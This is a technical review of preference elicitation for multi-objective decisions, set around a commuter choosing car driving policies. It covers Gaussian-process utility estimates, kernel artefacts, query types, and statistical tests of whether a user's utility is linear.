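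Both remedies helped the system find better options. The linear prior mean produced a large early gain, but when Zintgraf and colleagues kept it throughout, the results eventually fell below those with a zero mean, probably because the assumption of equal weights kept pulling the estimate away from the answers. They therefore switched to a zero mean after 5 queries. Virtual comparisons did not have this drawback, and the best combination was a linear mean at the start with virtual comparisons throughout. They leave finding a more principled way to decide when to drop the linear mean to future work.

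They also compared four types of query, each of which introduces one new option at a time:

- **Pairwise:** the user compares the new option with the last winner.
- **Ranking:** the user inserts the new option into a full ranking of everything seen so far.
- **Clustering:** the user picks a single best option and sorts the others into groups, such as good and bad.
- **Top-rank:** the user ranks the top few options and leaves the others in one group.

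The system converts each type of answer into pairwise comparisons, so the same GP can use them all. Clustering can produce many comparisons at once. If a user sorts eight options into one best, three good and four bad, the best beats each good one and each good one beats each bad one, which makes 15 comparisons. A ranking of eight options produces only seven comparisons between neighbours, but these determine the whole order, whereas seven separate pairwise answers might show only that one option beat all the others.

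Pairwise queries did worst, especially when the standard deviation of the errors rose from 0.01 to 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Full ranking generally did best, although its lead over clustering and top-rank was not significant with the larger errors. Zintgraf and colleagues think that ranking gives the system a better picture of the whole utility function, which helps it choose its next option.

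The comparison somewhat favours ranking because it counts queries rather than effort. At each step, the simulated user sorted the entire list again with fresh errors, and the system also kept the earlier answers, so a ranking query contained more judgments than a pairwise one. The authors reply that extra data cannot be the whole explanation, because ranking and clustering also levelled off at a higher utility.

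The simulated users' utilities were also sums of separate curves, so the value of one objective never depended on another. The tests therefore left out users such as a commuter who cares about speed only once she is sure of a comfortable ride. They also left out users with linear utilities, so they cannot show whether the method would identify a linear utility as linear.

### Tests on people

The advantage of ranking was less clear with human users. Zintgraf and colleagues recruited 50 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to choose among 50 job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. Participants followed a written description of someone's preferences, which the team had based on a known utility function. They had one minute for each of three query types, in random order; the team left out top-rank queries.

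On average, participants answered about 15 pairwise queries in a minute, compared with 8 to 10 ranking or clustering queries. All three types led to options of similar utility. Most participants found the effort acceptable, though slightly more of them complained about ranking. They most often felt that the system understood them when they answered pairwise queries, but they most often preferred ranking for a real decision tool. Clustering was the least popular, which surprised the researchers.

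These results suggest that people can work with any of the three types. The results are not evidence about the shape of people's own utility functions, because participants were acting out someone else's.

The team then tried the system on a real decision with the city of Amsterdam. They simulated two hours of rush-hour traffic in a busy area under 256 settings of the traffic controls and averaged ten runs for each setting. The 11 objectives covered delays and queues for different directions and types of road user. After removing the settings that others beat, the team had 75 candidates. Two of the city's traffic experts searched these candidates with both pairwise and ranking queries, and stopped when they were satisfied.

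| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Started with | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise queries | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking queries | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking and needed about half as many queries with it. Each spent longer on whichever type came first, so the times are weak evidence of which is faster. The experts chose the same setting with ranking but different settings with pairwise queries, so at least one of them made a different final choice with each query type. With two people and no way to know their true utilities, we can't tell which choice was better.

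### Elicitation with more objectives

Zintgraf and colleagues find the Pareto front before asking any questions. Huber and colleagues tested whether this still works with more objectives. They used EUBO on four test problems with three to nine objectives, and gave the simulated users a different kind of utility function in each: linear, piecewise linear, exponential, and one based on distance from an ideal point. Each run began with 12 to 30 random comparisons, depending on the problem, followed by 50 chosen with EUBO.

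In the problem with three objectives, asking about a front computed in advance worked better than searching for new options while asking. With six or nine objectives it did not, because the computed front was too coarse. Using a precomputed front often gave quick progress that then levelled off, while searching during the questions kept improving the results. Adding 64 virtual comparisons helped modestly. The method also tolerated errors, though it learned more slowly when users got 15% or 30% of the comparisons among the top 1% of options wrong.

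Lin and colleagues compared three sessions of 25 questions, with new experiments in between, against a single session of 75 questions after the first batch of experiments. With EUBO, the final results were not significantly different. If the same holds for people, a commuter could answer all the questions in one sitting, and the car could go on improving its policies afterwards.

Ozaki and colleagues try to learn more from each answer by letting users make improvement requests, in which they name the objective they would most like to improve in a given option. These requests give information about the slope of the utility function. If the commuter's utility is speed times comfort, she would ask for more speed under the gentle policy and more comfort under the fast one. If her utility were linear, she would ask for the same objective every time.

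*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the user reply in their own words. In each round, a language model asks the user two questions, then uses all the replies so far to judge which option the user would prefer in each of up to 64 pairs. A GP learns from these judgments in the usual way, and an acquisition function picks the next options to try. Having the language model score each option directly gave worse results than having it compare pairs.

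The experiments ran for eight rounds on each of ten test problems. LILO found better options than a system that received two error-free comparisons per round, though its lead over the other methods shrank in later rounds. In some cases, one written message per round helped more than 8 to 16 comparisons. This makes sense because a sentence such as "comfort matters most, but I need at least moderate speed" applies to every option at once.

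The users in these tests were also language models, and each had a written description of its utility function. A real commuter has no such description, so LILO would probably learn less from her messages than it did in these tests. The curvature of the estimate would also depend partly on how LILO's language model interpreted her words.

### Signs that the questioning is going wrong

The clearest warning of a poor estimate is that it ranks an option above another that beats it on every objective. A system can check for this without asking the user anything. In *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) note that a search guided by an estimated utility can recommend an option even when a nearby one is better on every objective. They added a local search that starts from each option the main search proposes and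 looks for improvements on all objectives. On six test problems, this produced options that were closer to the Pareto front and had higher utility than those from Lin and colleagues' method.

Another sign is that the questions move towards unachievable options. Lin and colleagues found that EUBO tended to do this when it could choose any combination of objective values within a broad range, which made the estimate of the best achievable option less accurate. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by showing users only outcomes that the system has already observed, so that users are not disappointed later. But this restriction made the GP method less effective, so a system may do better to include unobserved options that are probably achievable.

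If the current favourite no longer appears in the questions while the system keeps comparing other options with one another, the acquisition function may be stuck in the way Astudillo and colleagues describe. If removing the linear prior mean sharply changes the recommendation, the original recommendation depended more on the assumption of equal weights than on the user's answers.

Finally, the system can repeat the search from a different starting pair or with another type of query. A different result may mean that the first search stopped too early, or that the user likes several options about equally. In either case, the system can let her choose from a short menu. Huber and colleagues built such menus by extending EUBO from two options to several, and found that menus of 4 or 16 options helped most when the answers were few or noisy.

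## In what sense the estimate is non-linear

The commuter's fitted utility will usually be curved. The curvature may reflect her preferences, but it can also come from the kernel or from the assumptions about her errors. Only curvature that reflects her preferences is a reason to think a linear utility would serve her badly.

### How the kernel sets the form

Suppose the prior mean is zero, as in most preference models. Call the preferred option in answer j aⱼ and the rejected one bⱼ. Combining two formulas from Chu and Ghahramani gives the fitted utility of any option x:

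û(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ [k(x, aⱼ) − k(x, bⱼ)], with cⱼ = φ(zⱼ) / (s√2 Φ(zⱼ)).

Here zⱼ is the winner's fitted utility minus the loser's in answer j, divided by s√2. Each answer adds a copy of the kernel centred on the winner and subtracts an equal copy centred on the loser. The weight cⱼ is always positive, and it is larger for answers that are less probable under the fit. If s√2 is 1, the weight is 0.80 when the fitted utilities are equal, 0.06 when the winner's is higher by 2, and 1.53 when the loser's is higher by 1. Other methods of approximating the posterior change the weights, but the expected utility is still a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the options compared.

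With the linear kernel, the bracket becomes Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ(aⱼᵢ − bⱼᵢ), where aⱼᵢ and bⱼᵢ are the two options' scores on objective i. This is a weighted sum of x's scores, and a sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum. The estimate is therefore linear whatever the user answers, even if her true utility is speed times comfort.

With the squared exponential, or Gaussian, kernel, each copy is a bump that fades to zero in every direction. A finite sum of bumps also fades to zero, so the fit can't be a sloping line. It can't be exactly straight over a smaller region either. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) explains that this kernel assumes an analytic function, meaning one whose values around any single point determine it everywhere. If the fit matched a linear function over a small region, it would match that function everywhere and could not fade to zero. The one exception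 is a fit that is zero everywhere, which happens if the commuter prefers gentle to fast once and fast to gentle once, so that the two answers cancel.

Asking more questions doesn't change this. The function space of the squared exponential kernel also contains limits of ever longer sums of bumps. *Adaptive Learning in Cartesian Product of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) restates a theorem that this space contains no polynomials or constants except zero. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) extends the result to a much larger class of kernels.

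Zintgraf and colleagues use a linear prior mean for the first few questions, which only adds a linear term to the non-linear terms from their squared exponential kernel. With this prior mean, the estimate is exactly linear before the first question and becomes non-linear after the first answer.

### One answer under two kernels

Take a user with a single objective x who has answered one question: she prefers x = 1 to x = 0. Let the squared exponential kernel have a variance of 1 and a value of 0.5 between the two points, so that k(x, x′) = 2^(−(x−x′)²). The prior variance of the utility gap is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ gives the gap the same prior variance. If the noise on the gap also has variance 1, the most probable gap is 0.506 under either kernel, as in the earlier calculation for one answer. The fitted utilities are

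squared exponential: û(x) = 0.506 (2^(−(x−1)²) − 2^(−x²))

linear: û(x) = 0.506x.

| Kernel | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length scale 0.85 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Squared exponential, length scale 10 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 1.52 |

The first row is the kernel just described, and the second is a variant with a longer length scale. All three rows fit the user's answer equally well, because the utility gap between 0 and 1 is the same in each. But in the first row, utility peaks at about x = 1.4 and is lower at 3 than at 1, which is wrong if more is better for this user. The curve falls because the estimate returns to the prior mean of zero away from the options she compared, not because of anything in her answer.

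The posterior is much less definite than the fitted curve, and gives a 43% chance that 3 is better than 1. The mistake would therefore do the most harm in a system that used the curve and ignored its uncertainty.

The linear kernel can also produce a bad estimate from one answer. If the commuter prefers gentle to fast and the prior mean is zero, the fitted weights on speed and comfort are equal in size and opposite in sign, because gentle has 0.6 less speed and 0.6 more comfort. The estimate is linear, but the weight on speed is negative, so estimated utility falls as speed rises. Checking that an estimate is linear therefore does not replace the monotonicity methods described earlier.

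The second row of the table shows how a squared exponential kernel can come close to a straight line. The length scale is 10, and the variance is about 100, which keeps the prior variance of the gap at 1. The three steps from 0 to 3 now add 0.51, 0.50 and 0.48. When x is small compared with the length scale ℓ, the difference between the two bumps is approximately

(2x − 1) / (2ℓ²)

times the variance, and this is a straight line. Further out, the curve bends more, and it starts to fall at about x = 10.5.

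With more data, a long length scale doesn't always give a nearly straight fit. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) shows that for numerical data, the fit tends towards a polynomial or a spline as the length scale grows, depending on the kernel. The polynomial may be a straight line, a parabola or something more complicated.

Changing to another common kernel would not make the estimate linear. A Matérn kernel, for example, would still give a curved estimate because its bumps also fade to zero. Karvonen and Oates recommend a low-order Matérn kernel as a default, which assumes a rougher function than the squared exponential kernel does. They object to the squared exponential kernel mainly because it is overconfident. In one of their examples, all the data lie in one corner of a square, but the model has almost no uncertainty well outside that corner. That example uses noise-free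 numerical data, so a few noisy comparisons would leave more uncertainty.

A designer can also add a linear kernel to a squared exponential one. *Adaptive Learning in Cartesian Product of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* describes this combination as useful when a function has both linear and non-linear parts. The estimate is then a weighted sum of the inputs plus a smooth non-linear term. It can continue a linear trend far beyond the data, but it is exactly linear only if the non-linear term has zero variance.

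### Trade-offs and scale

Apart from these artefacts of the kernel, the user's own utility may be non-linear in two ways. She has *non-linear trade-offs* if the rate at which she would trade one objective for another varies, as it does when her utility is speed × comfort. She has a *non-linear scale* if her utility is a non-linear function of a weighted sum, such as √(0.7 × speed + 0.3 × comfort).

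Taking the square root of the weighted sum doesn't change the commuter's trade-offs, because any exchange that keeps the sum the same also keeps its root the same. The fast policy still has a higher utility than the gentle one, 0.83 against 0.67. The root changes only the distances between utilities, so when outcomes are certain, she makes the same choices as she would with the plain weighted sum.

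No such change of scale turns speed times comfort into a weighted sum. Under speed times comfort, (0.3, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.3) both have a utility of 0.18, while their midpoint, (0.45, 0.45), is better, at about 0.20. Under a weighted sum, the midpoint of two equally good options is always exactly as good as they are, and changing the scale cannot give different utilities to options that had the same one. Comparisons can reveal this difference because it affects her choices.

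A single objective involves no trade-offs, so the curve in the one-answer example can only be an artefact or a matter of scale. If more of the objective is always better, the downward part of the curve must be an artefact.

A utility can have both kinds of curvature, as (speed × comfort)² does. The two can look similar in a plot of the estimate, since both make the surface bend.

### What error-free comparisons identify

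Suppose that the commuter never makes a mistake and that the car may ask about every possible pair of sure outcomes. Let u be her utility function and g any strictly increasing function. Then

u(a) > u(b) exactly when g(u(a)) > g(u(b)),

so someone with the utility g(u) would give the same answer to every question. The car cannot tell the two apart.

Conversely, if two utility functions u and w lead to the same answers, including which options are equally good, then w is an increasing transformation of u. Two options with the same utility under u also have the same utility under w, so w(x) depends only on u(x), and we can write w(x) = g(u(x)). Whenever u(a) > u(b), w(a) > w(b) as well, so g is increasing. Error-free comparisons of sure outcomes therefore determine the utility function only up to an increasing transformation.

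In principle, comparisons can establish whether the commuter's trade-offs are linear, but error-free answers give no information about the scale of her utility. Economists call a utility function *ordinal* if only its ranking has meaning, and *cardinal* if the sizes of the differences do too. Benavoli and Azzimonti treat the utility in their model of consistent preferences as ordinal and set the kernel's variance to 1. The model still produces a definite curve, because it keeps the functions in the prior that agree with the answers and averages over them. The answers constrain only the order of the options, so any further spacing between them on the curve comes from the prior.

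### What the errors add

The car can use the commuter's errors to infer the missing distances. If it had the exact probability that she chooses a over b, it could solve the probit formula for the utility gap. Suppose she chooses a over b 84% of the time and b over c 84% of the time. Each gap is then s√2, so she should choose a over c 98% of the time. These probabilities determine her utilities apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

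*Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) examines when this works. It requires only that a larger utility gap goes with a higher choice frequency, whichever options are involved, so the bell curve is not needed. Suppose P(a, b) is the frequency with which someone chooses a over b, and u(a) is the utility of a. Then if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), it follows that P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d), because the first inequality means u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), which rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). If this condition holds and the set of options is rich enough, a utility function of this kind exists, and it is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Establishing this does not require anyone to choose between gambles.

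The method fails for choices that people always make the same way. Davidson and Marschak give the example of someone who always takes six cents over five and thousands of dollars over nothing. Equal frequencies would imply equal gaps in utility, which they call "intuitively absurd". The same problem arises with the commuter, who would nearly always choose the gentle policy over the timid one because it is better on both objectives, even if the difference matters little to her. A probit model could fit her consistency only with a large gap in utility.

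The distances also depend on errors having the same spread everywhere. Suppose that the commuter's utility is a weighted sum s, but that her errors are proportional, so that she perceives each option's s multiplied by a random factor e^ε. She then prefers a when

s(a)e^ε > s(b)e^ε′, which is the same as ln s(a) + ε > ln s(b) + ε′.

If ε and ε′ are Gaussian, this is exactly the probit model with ln s as the utility function. A person with utility s and proportional errors gives the same pattern of answers as one with utility ln s and constant errors, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. A probit model will estimate the utility as ln s in both cases, so the estimated difference in utility between s = 0.1 and s = 0.2 will be as large as that between s = 0.4 and s = 0.8.

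Chu and Ghahramani note that one could in principle assume any distribution for the noise. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that the choice strongly affects how much the comparisons reveal. They study a close relative of the probit model, in which errors follow a Boltzmann distribution, and prove that unlimited noisy comparisons contain more information about the underlying reward than unlimited error-free ones. They add that this does not hold for many other forms of noise. If the commuter simply pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, for example, her choice frequencies would reveal only the order of the options.

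Exact frequencies also take many answers to estimate. If she compared the same two options 50 times and chose one of them 84% of the time, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, and the gap could easily be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 units. A Gaussian process does better by pooling answers about different pairs. But if a commuter answers only a few dozen questions in total, most of the information about scale will come from the prior.

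### Why choice frequencies need not reveal attitude to risk

A scale that correctly describes how often the commuter makes mistakes may still be wrong for predicting which gambles she would take. Davidson and Marschak treat the claim that the scale also applies to gambles as a separate hypothesis, with its own test. If it does apply, an even chance of a or b should have a utility halfway between u(a) and u(b), so a person should choose a over the gamble exactly as often as she chooses the gamble over b.

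Suppose that a is one unit above b on the scale from choice frequencies, with s√2 equal to 1, and that the commuter dislikes risk, so she considers the even gamble only as good as a sure option a quarter of the way from b to a. She would choose a over the gamble 77% of the time but the gamble over b only 60% of the time. Even if the scale fit her choices between sure outcomes perfectly, it would still give the gamble too high a utility.

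Economists have argued for decades about whether the two scales are the same. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, distinguish a utility for gambles from a measure of differences in preference, and give the necessary and sufficient conditions for them to agree. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) attribute a middle position to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, in which utility represents differences in preference but is still empirically connected to choices. On any of these views, a scale derived from errors describes attitude to risk only if some further condition holds, and a probit model fitted to sure outcomes does not test that condition.

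The direct way to learn someone's attitude to risk is to ask about gambles. If the worst option has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, then a sure option that the commuter likes exactly as much as an even chance of the two has utility ½. Gambles with other probabilities give the rest of the scale. This construction goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, and it determines utility except for the choice of zero point and unit. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards that a system learns from preferences between lotteries over runs.

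### What each criterion needs

Under SER, an increasing transformation of the utility preserves the order of the value vectors, so the best policy stays the same. If a user's trade-offs are linear, a linear utility will therefore pick the right policy for her under SER, even if her scale is strongly curved.

Under ESR, the system averages utilities over runs, so the distances between them matter. Suppose one policy gives (1, 1) on half the days and (0, 0) on the others, while a second gives (0.4, 0.4) every day. If s is a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, the first policy is an even gamble between s = 1 and s = 0, and the second always gives s = 0.4.

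| Utility function | Gamble, ESR | Sure 0.4, ESR | Gamble, SER | Sure 0.4, SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| √s | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Under SER, the gamble is better with either function. Under ESR, it is better with s and worse with √s, even though both functions imply the same answer in every error-free comparison of sure outcomes. Under ESR, only changes to the utility function's zero point and unit always preserve the ranking of policies. If each policy's return vector were the same every day, the two criteria would agree and the scale would not matter.

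Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learning rewards. Most types of data they study are enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but error-free comparisons give only a ranking of runs, which isn't enough when outcomes are random.

The ambiguity about scale is therefore harmless in the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, whose users compare value vectors, but it matters for Malerba and Mannion, who train under ESR. Malerba and Mannion note that the same utility function can take single rewards, running totals or values as input, because all of these have the same number of dimensions. This is mathematically correct, but sharing the same number of dimensions does not supply the scale that ESR needs.

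The one-answer example shows what can happen if a system doesn't account for this. The user has said only that 1 is better than 0. Suppose the system uses her fitted utility under ESR to compare a sure 1 with an even chance of 0 or 2. The linear estimate gives both options 0.51, while the first squared exponential kernel gives the sure option 0.25 and the gamble about −0.02. The kernel alone would make the system act as if she strongly disliked risk.

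Asking the commuter about single days instead of averages would make the estimate apply to the right kind of outcome. It would still not determine the utility's scale, so a system that uses ESR should also ask some questions about gambles. Alternatively, the system could learn the utility of a whole policy, including its good and bad days. Benavoli and colleagues' AI assistant similarly learns a utility for acts, whose outcomes depend on the circumstances, without assuming that this utility is an average over outcomes. But describing a policy's whole range of days takes many more dimensions than a value vector, so she would probably have to answer more questions.

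### How to read "almost certain"

Malerba and Mannion's "almost certain" is correct for the method they cite, and one can prove a stronger claim for the usual kernel. If a utility function is linear, its values at 0, 1 and 2 lie on a line, so u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2) = 0. Under the first squared exponential kernel in the example, this quantity has a Gaussian prior with a variance of about 2.1, so the probability that it is exactly zero is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the user's answers, so an exactly linear utility would still have probability zero even if the user had one and answered thousands of questions.

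The estimate is therefore as certain to be non-linear for a user with a linear utility as for any other user, so its non-linearity alone is no evidence about her utility. Likewise, a linear estimate from the linear kernel is no evidence that her utility is linear, because that kernel gives linear estimates for everyone. The amount and pattern of curvature can still be informative if a curved model fits the answers clearly better than a linear one.

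## Testing whether the user's own utility is non-linear

A squared exponential kernel produces a curved estimate for every user, so the fitted function can't show whether the commuter's own utility is curved. But if that utility is a weighted sum, certain patterns of answers are impossible, whatever the fitting method, and the car can ask questions that test for them.

### Shifts and midpoints

Suppose the commuter prefers the gentle policy, at (0.3, 0.8), to the fast one, at (0.9, 0.2). Better suspension would add 0.2 of comfort to both. If her utility is a weighted sum, both policies gain the same amount, so she should still prefer the gentle one. For any options a and b and any change d, a linear utility gives

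u(a + d) − u(b + d) = u(a) − u(b).

With a linear utility, adding the same amounts to both options therefore never reverses a preference. But if her utility is speed times comfort, the gentle policy goes from 0.24 to 0.30 and the fast one from 0.18 to 0.36, so she switches to preferring the fast one. The shift test checks for such reversals.

The midpoint test uses two options, a and b, and the option m halfway between them. A linear utility puts u(m) halfway between u(a) and u(b), so m can't be better than both or worse than both. The option halfway between fast and gentle is (0.6, 0.5). If utility is speed times comfort, this option's utility is 0.30, which is higher than that of either fast or gentle.

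The midpoint test is a special case of the shift test. The step from a to m is the same as the step from m to b, so shifting the pair (a, m) by one step gives (m, b). If the commuter's utility is linear and she prefers m to a, she must also prefer b to m.

Both tests detect non-linear trade-offs but not a non-linear scale, because such a scale leaves her ranking of sure options the same as under a linear utility. If no shift ever reversed any of her preferences, and those preferences had no sudden jumps, her trade-offs would have to be linear. But the car can check only a few shifts, and her trade-offs might be linear among comfortable rides but not among rough ones.

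The options in these questions must be the kind of outcome the utility function applies to. If the utility is over averages, the car can offer (0.6, 0.5) by driving fast on half the days and gently on the others. If the utility is over single days, the car has to describe one drive that scores (0.6, 0.5), because a mixture of fast and gentle days never includes such a drive.

### Allowing for mistakes

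A single reversal proves little, since the commuter sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose each round of the midpoint test asks her to compare m with a and then m with b, and her errors are symmetric and independent. If her utility is linear, the utility of m is halfway between those of a and b, so if she picks m over a with probability p, she picks m over b with probability 1 − p. The chance that she picks m both times is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

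If the user's utility is an increasing transformation of a linear one, the two gaps can differ in size, so she might almost always prefer m to a and be nearly undecided between m and b. But m is still no better than one of the two, so it wins that comparison at most half the time and wins both with probability at most 1/2. The probability that m wins both in five straight rounds is therefore at most 1/32, or about 3%, compared with at most 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, for a linear utility.

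Five straight wins would be strong evidence, but a commuter with a curved utility would rarely produce them. Suppose her utility is speed times comfort and the noise on a utility gap has a standard deviation of 0.1, so she chooses gentle over fast 73% of the time. She then prefers the midpoint to fast 88% of the time and to gentle 73% of the time. The midpoint beats both in 64% of rounds, so the chance that it does so five times in a row is only 11%.

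Counting wins over more rounds is better. In 20 rounds, which take 40 questions, the probability of ten or more wins is at most 1.4% if her utility is linear, but 94% if it is speed times comfort. Ruling out every increasing transformation of a linear utility is harder. It takes 15 wins out of 20 to bring the probability under those utilities down to about 2%, and she would get that many only 22% of the time if her utility is speed times comfort.

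The car can do better by choosing a and b that she likes almost equally. If she likes them exactly equally, an increasing transformation of a weighted sum gives m the same utility as a and b, and the limit falls back to 1/4.

These probabilities also depend on how the car runs the test. If the commuter has a fixed wrong idea about the midpoint policy, five rounds with the same three options repeat the same mistake, so each round should use new options. The car also has to decide in advance which result it is looking for. Under a linear utility, a switch from gentle to fast in the shift test has a probability of at most 1/4, but a switch in either direction can have a probability of 1/2.

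### Comparing a linear model with a flexible one

The car can also fit one model with a linear kernel and another with a flexible kernel, and see which explains the answers better. One way is to compare their marginal likelihoods, also called the evidence, which systems also use to choose a kernel's settings.

This example uses the two kernels and the noise level from the earlier example with one answer, and places a, m and b at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. In each of five rounds, the user compares m with a and with b, and prefers m both times. The utility gap between neighbours and the noise on it have the same variance, so under the linear kernel the chance p that she prefers m to a is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 before she answers. Her chance of preferring m to b is 1 − p, so the evidence for her ten answers is the average of p⁵(1 − p)⁵, which is 1/2,772. Under the squared exponential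 kernel, the gaps on either side of m are almost unrelated, and the evidence is about 1/33, 85 times that under the linear kernel.

Now suppose she prefers m to a and b to m in all five rounds, as someone with a linear utility might. The evidence is 1/11 under the linear kernel and about 1/40 under the flexible one, a ratio of only 3.6 in favour of linearity. Forty such answers would raise the ratio to about 14. The flexible model can also produce straight lines, so answers that fit a line are much weaker evidence against it than a few reversals are against the linear model.

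The comparison can mislead in several ways:

- **Scale.** If the commuter has linear trade-offs but makes proportional errors, a probit model sees a curved scale, and the flexible kernel may win for that reason alone. The car should also fit a third model, in which utility is an increasing curve of a weighted sum. The flexible kernel has to beat this model as well before the result says anything about trade-offs.
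- **A poor flexible model.** Estimates from a squared exponential kernel can slope downwards or return to zero away from the data, so the linear kernel can win even if her utility is curved. Adding a linear kernel to the flexible one makes the comparison fairer.
- **The length scale.** With a very long length scale, the flexible model can be nearly linear too, and the two then have almost the same evidence. A tie means that her utility could be close to linear, not that the answers contain no information.

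Another way to compare the models is to hold back some answers and see which model predicts them better. This can take many answers, because a curved utility and a weighted sum usually rank two options the same way. For example, if speed and comfort are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, speed times comfort and speed plus comfort rank two random options differently only 1 time in 12.

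Take an option whose higher score is M and lower score is m. The options with a smaller sum but a larger product fill an area of

(M² − m²)/2 − Mm ln(M/m).

This area averages 1/24 over all options. Either option in a pair can have the larger sum, so the two functions disagree on twice that fraction of random pairs, or 1/12.

Suppose the commuter's answers match the curved model's prediction in 80% of these disagreements. Then at least 12 out of 16 answers would match it about four times in five, compared with about 4% of the time if neither model were better. The car would need about 190 held-out answers to find 16 disagreements among random pairs. In half of random pairs, one option is better on both objectives, and leaving these pairs out reduces the number to about 96. Asking only about pairs on which the two fitted models disagree reduces it to 16.

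### Using gambles to test the scale

None of these tests establishes whether a commuter with linear trade-offs has a utility scale that is curved in the way that matters under ESR, so the car has to offer her gambles. If her utility is linear, an even chance of a or b is exactly as good as getting their midpoint for certain, because both have the same average. She should then choose each about half the time, and would pick the sure option in at least 15 of 20 such questions with a probability of only about 2%.

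The gamble test and the midpoint test can give different results:

| Utility function | Midpoint (0.6, 0.5) against fast and gentle | Sure (0.5, 0.5) against an even chance of (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of speed and comfort | All equal | Equal |
| Square root of that average | All equal | Sure option better, 0.71 to 0.50 |
| Speed × comfort | Midpoint better than both | Gamble better, 0.50 to 0.25 |
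| Square root of speed × comfort | Midpoint better than both | Equal |

The last utility function passes this gamble test because it happens to be linear between (0, 0) and (1, 1). A gamble between the fast and gentle policies would show that it is non-linear.

To estimate the whole scale, the car needs a model of how people make mistakes about gambles. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, add a random error to the expected utility of each gamble. The error follows a Gumbel distribution, which is close to a bell curve but leads to a simpler formula. If W and Y are two gambles, the chance of choosing W is

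1 / (1 + exp(−(E[u(W)] − E[u(Y)]) / σ)),

where σ is the size of the errors. As in the probit model, only the ratio of utility to noise matters, so Chen and Liu fix the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1.

They then find the utility function and the value of σ that make the user's answers most probable. This probability depends on u only at the outcomes that appear in the gambles, so the computer needs to find only those values and can join them with straight lines. Chen and Liu show that the problem is convex, so a standard solver can handle it, and that the solution is unique if the questions are varied enough. Their error bound is proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers, so halving the bound takes about four times as many answers.

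The method is biased as a test for curvature because it requires the utility function to be concave, so the function can bend only toward risk aversion. A linear function is allowed, but if the commuter's true utility is linear, random errors can only make the estimate look risk-averse. A fairer test would drop this requirement and check whether the fitted curve predicts new choices better than a straight line.

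*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes how to choose which gambles to ask about. Each question compares a sure outcome with a gamble between the worst and best outcomes. The sure outcome is the one whose utility has the widest range of possible values, and the chance of the best outcome is set so that either answer halves that range. For example, if outcomes run from 0 to 1 and the utility function is concave with a slope of at most 10, the utility of 0.1 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. This is the widest range, so the first question compares a sure 0.1 with a 55% chance of 1 and a 45% chance of 0. If the user takes the sure outcome, its utility is at least 0.55.

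That rules out a linear scale, under which the sure outcome would have a utility of only 0.1, but only if the answer is reliable. In their introduction, Chen and Liu cite evidence that people make the same risky choice again about 75–85% of the time. A method that discards every utility function that conflicts with an answer could therefore discard the true one, so a careful system would repeat the questions that decide the result.

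Both methods apply to a single quantity, such as money. If the commuter has linear trade-offs, her weighted sum can serve as that quantity. If not, the car can use gambles to measure her utility along one line of options, such as from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For any other option, it can then look for the point on the line that she likes equally well. The car therefore doesn't need gambles over every combination of speed and comfort.

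The gamble test assumes that the user values a gamble by its expected utility. Someone who dislikes uncertainty itself, or who overweights small probabilities, may fail the test for reasons other than the shape of their utility function.

### Evidence from a robot playing golf

Simulations can't show whether people have curved utilities, because the experimenter chooses the simulated users' utility functions. Zintgraf and colleagues, for example, chose the curves in their simulations. Simulations can still show how each model performs when its assumptions are right or wrong.

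*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh et al., 2020) compared a GP with a linear model on simulated users whose utilities were either linear or quadratic with random coefficients. The simulated tasks involved a car being cut off by another car and a robot hitting a falling capsule into a basket. Each model learned from the answers to up to 200 questions. When utilities were quadratic, the GP predicted the users' answers more accurately, and the linear model's accuracy varied widely from run to run. When utilities were linear, the linear model learned faster, but the GP eventually caught up.

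A later version of the work, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), added a swimming robot described by ten features. On this robot, the GP was still behind after 200 questions when the true utility was linear. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of features. Each condition had only five runs, so small differences between the models mean little.

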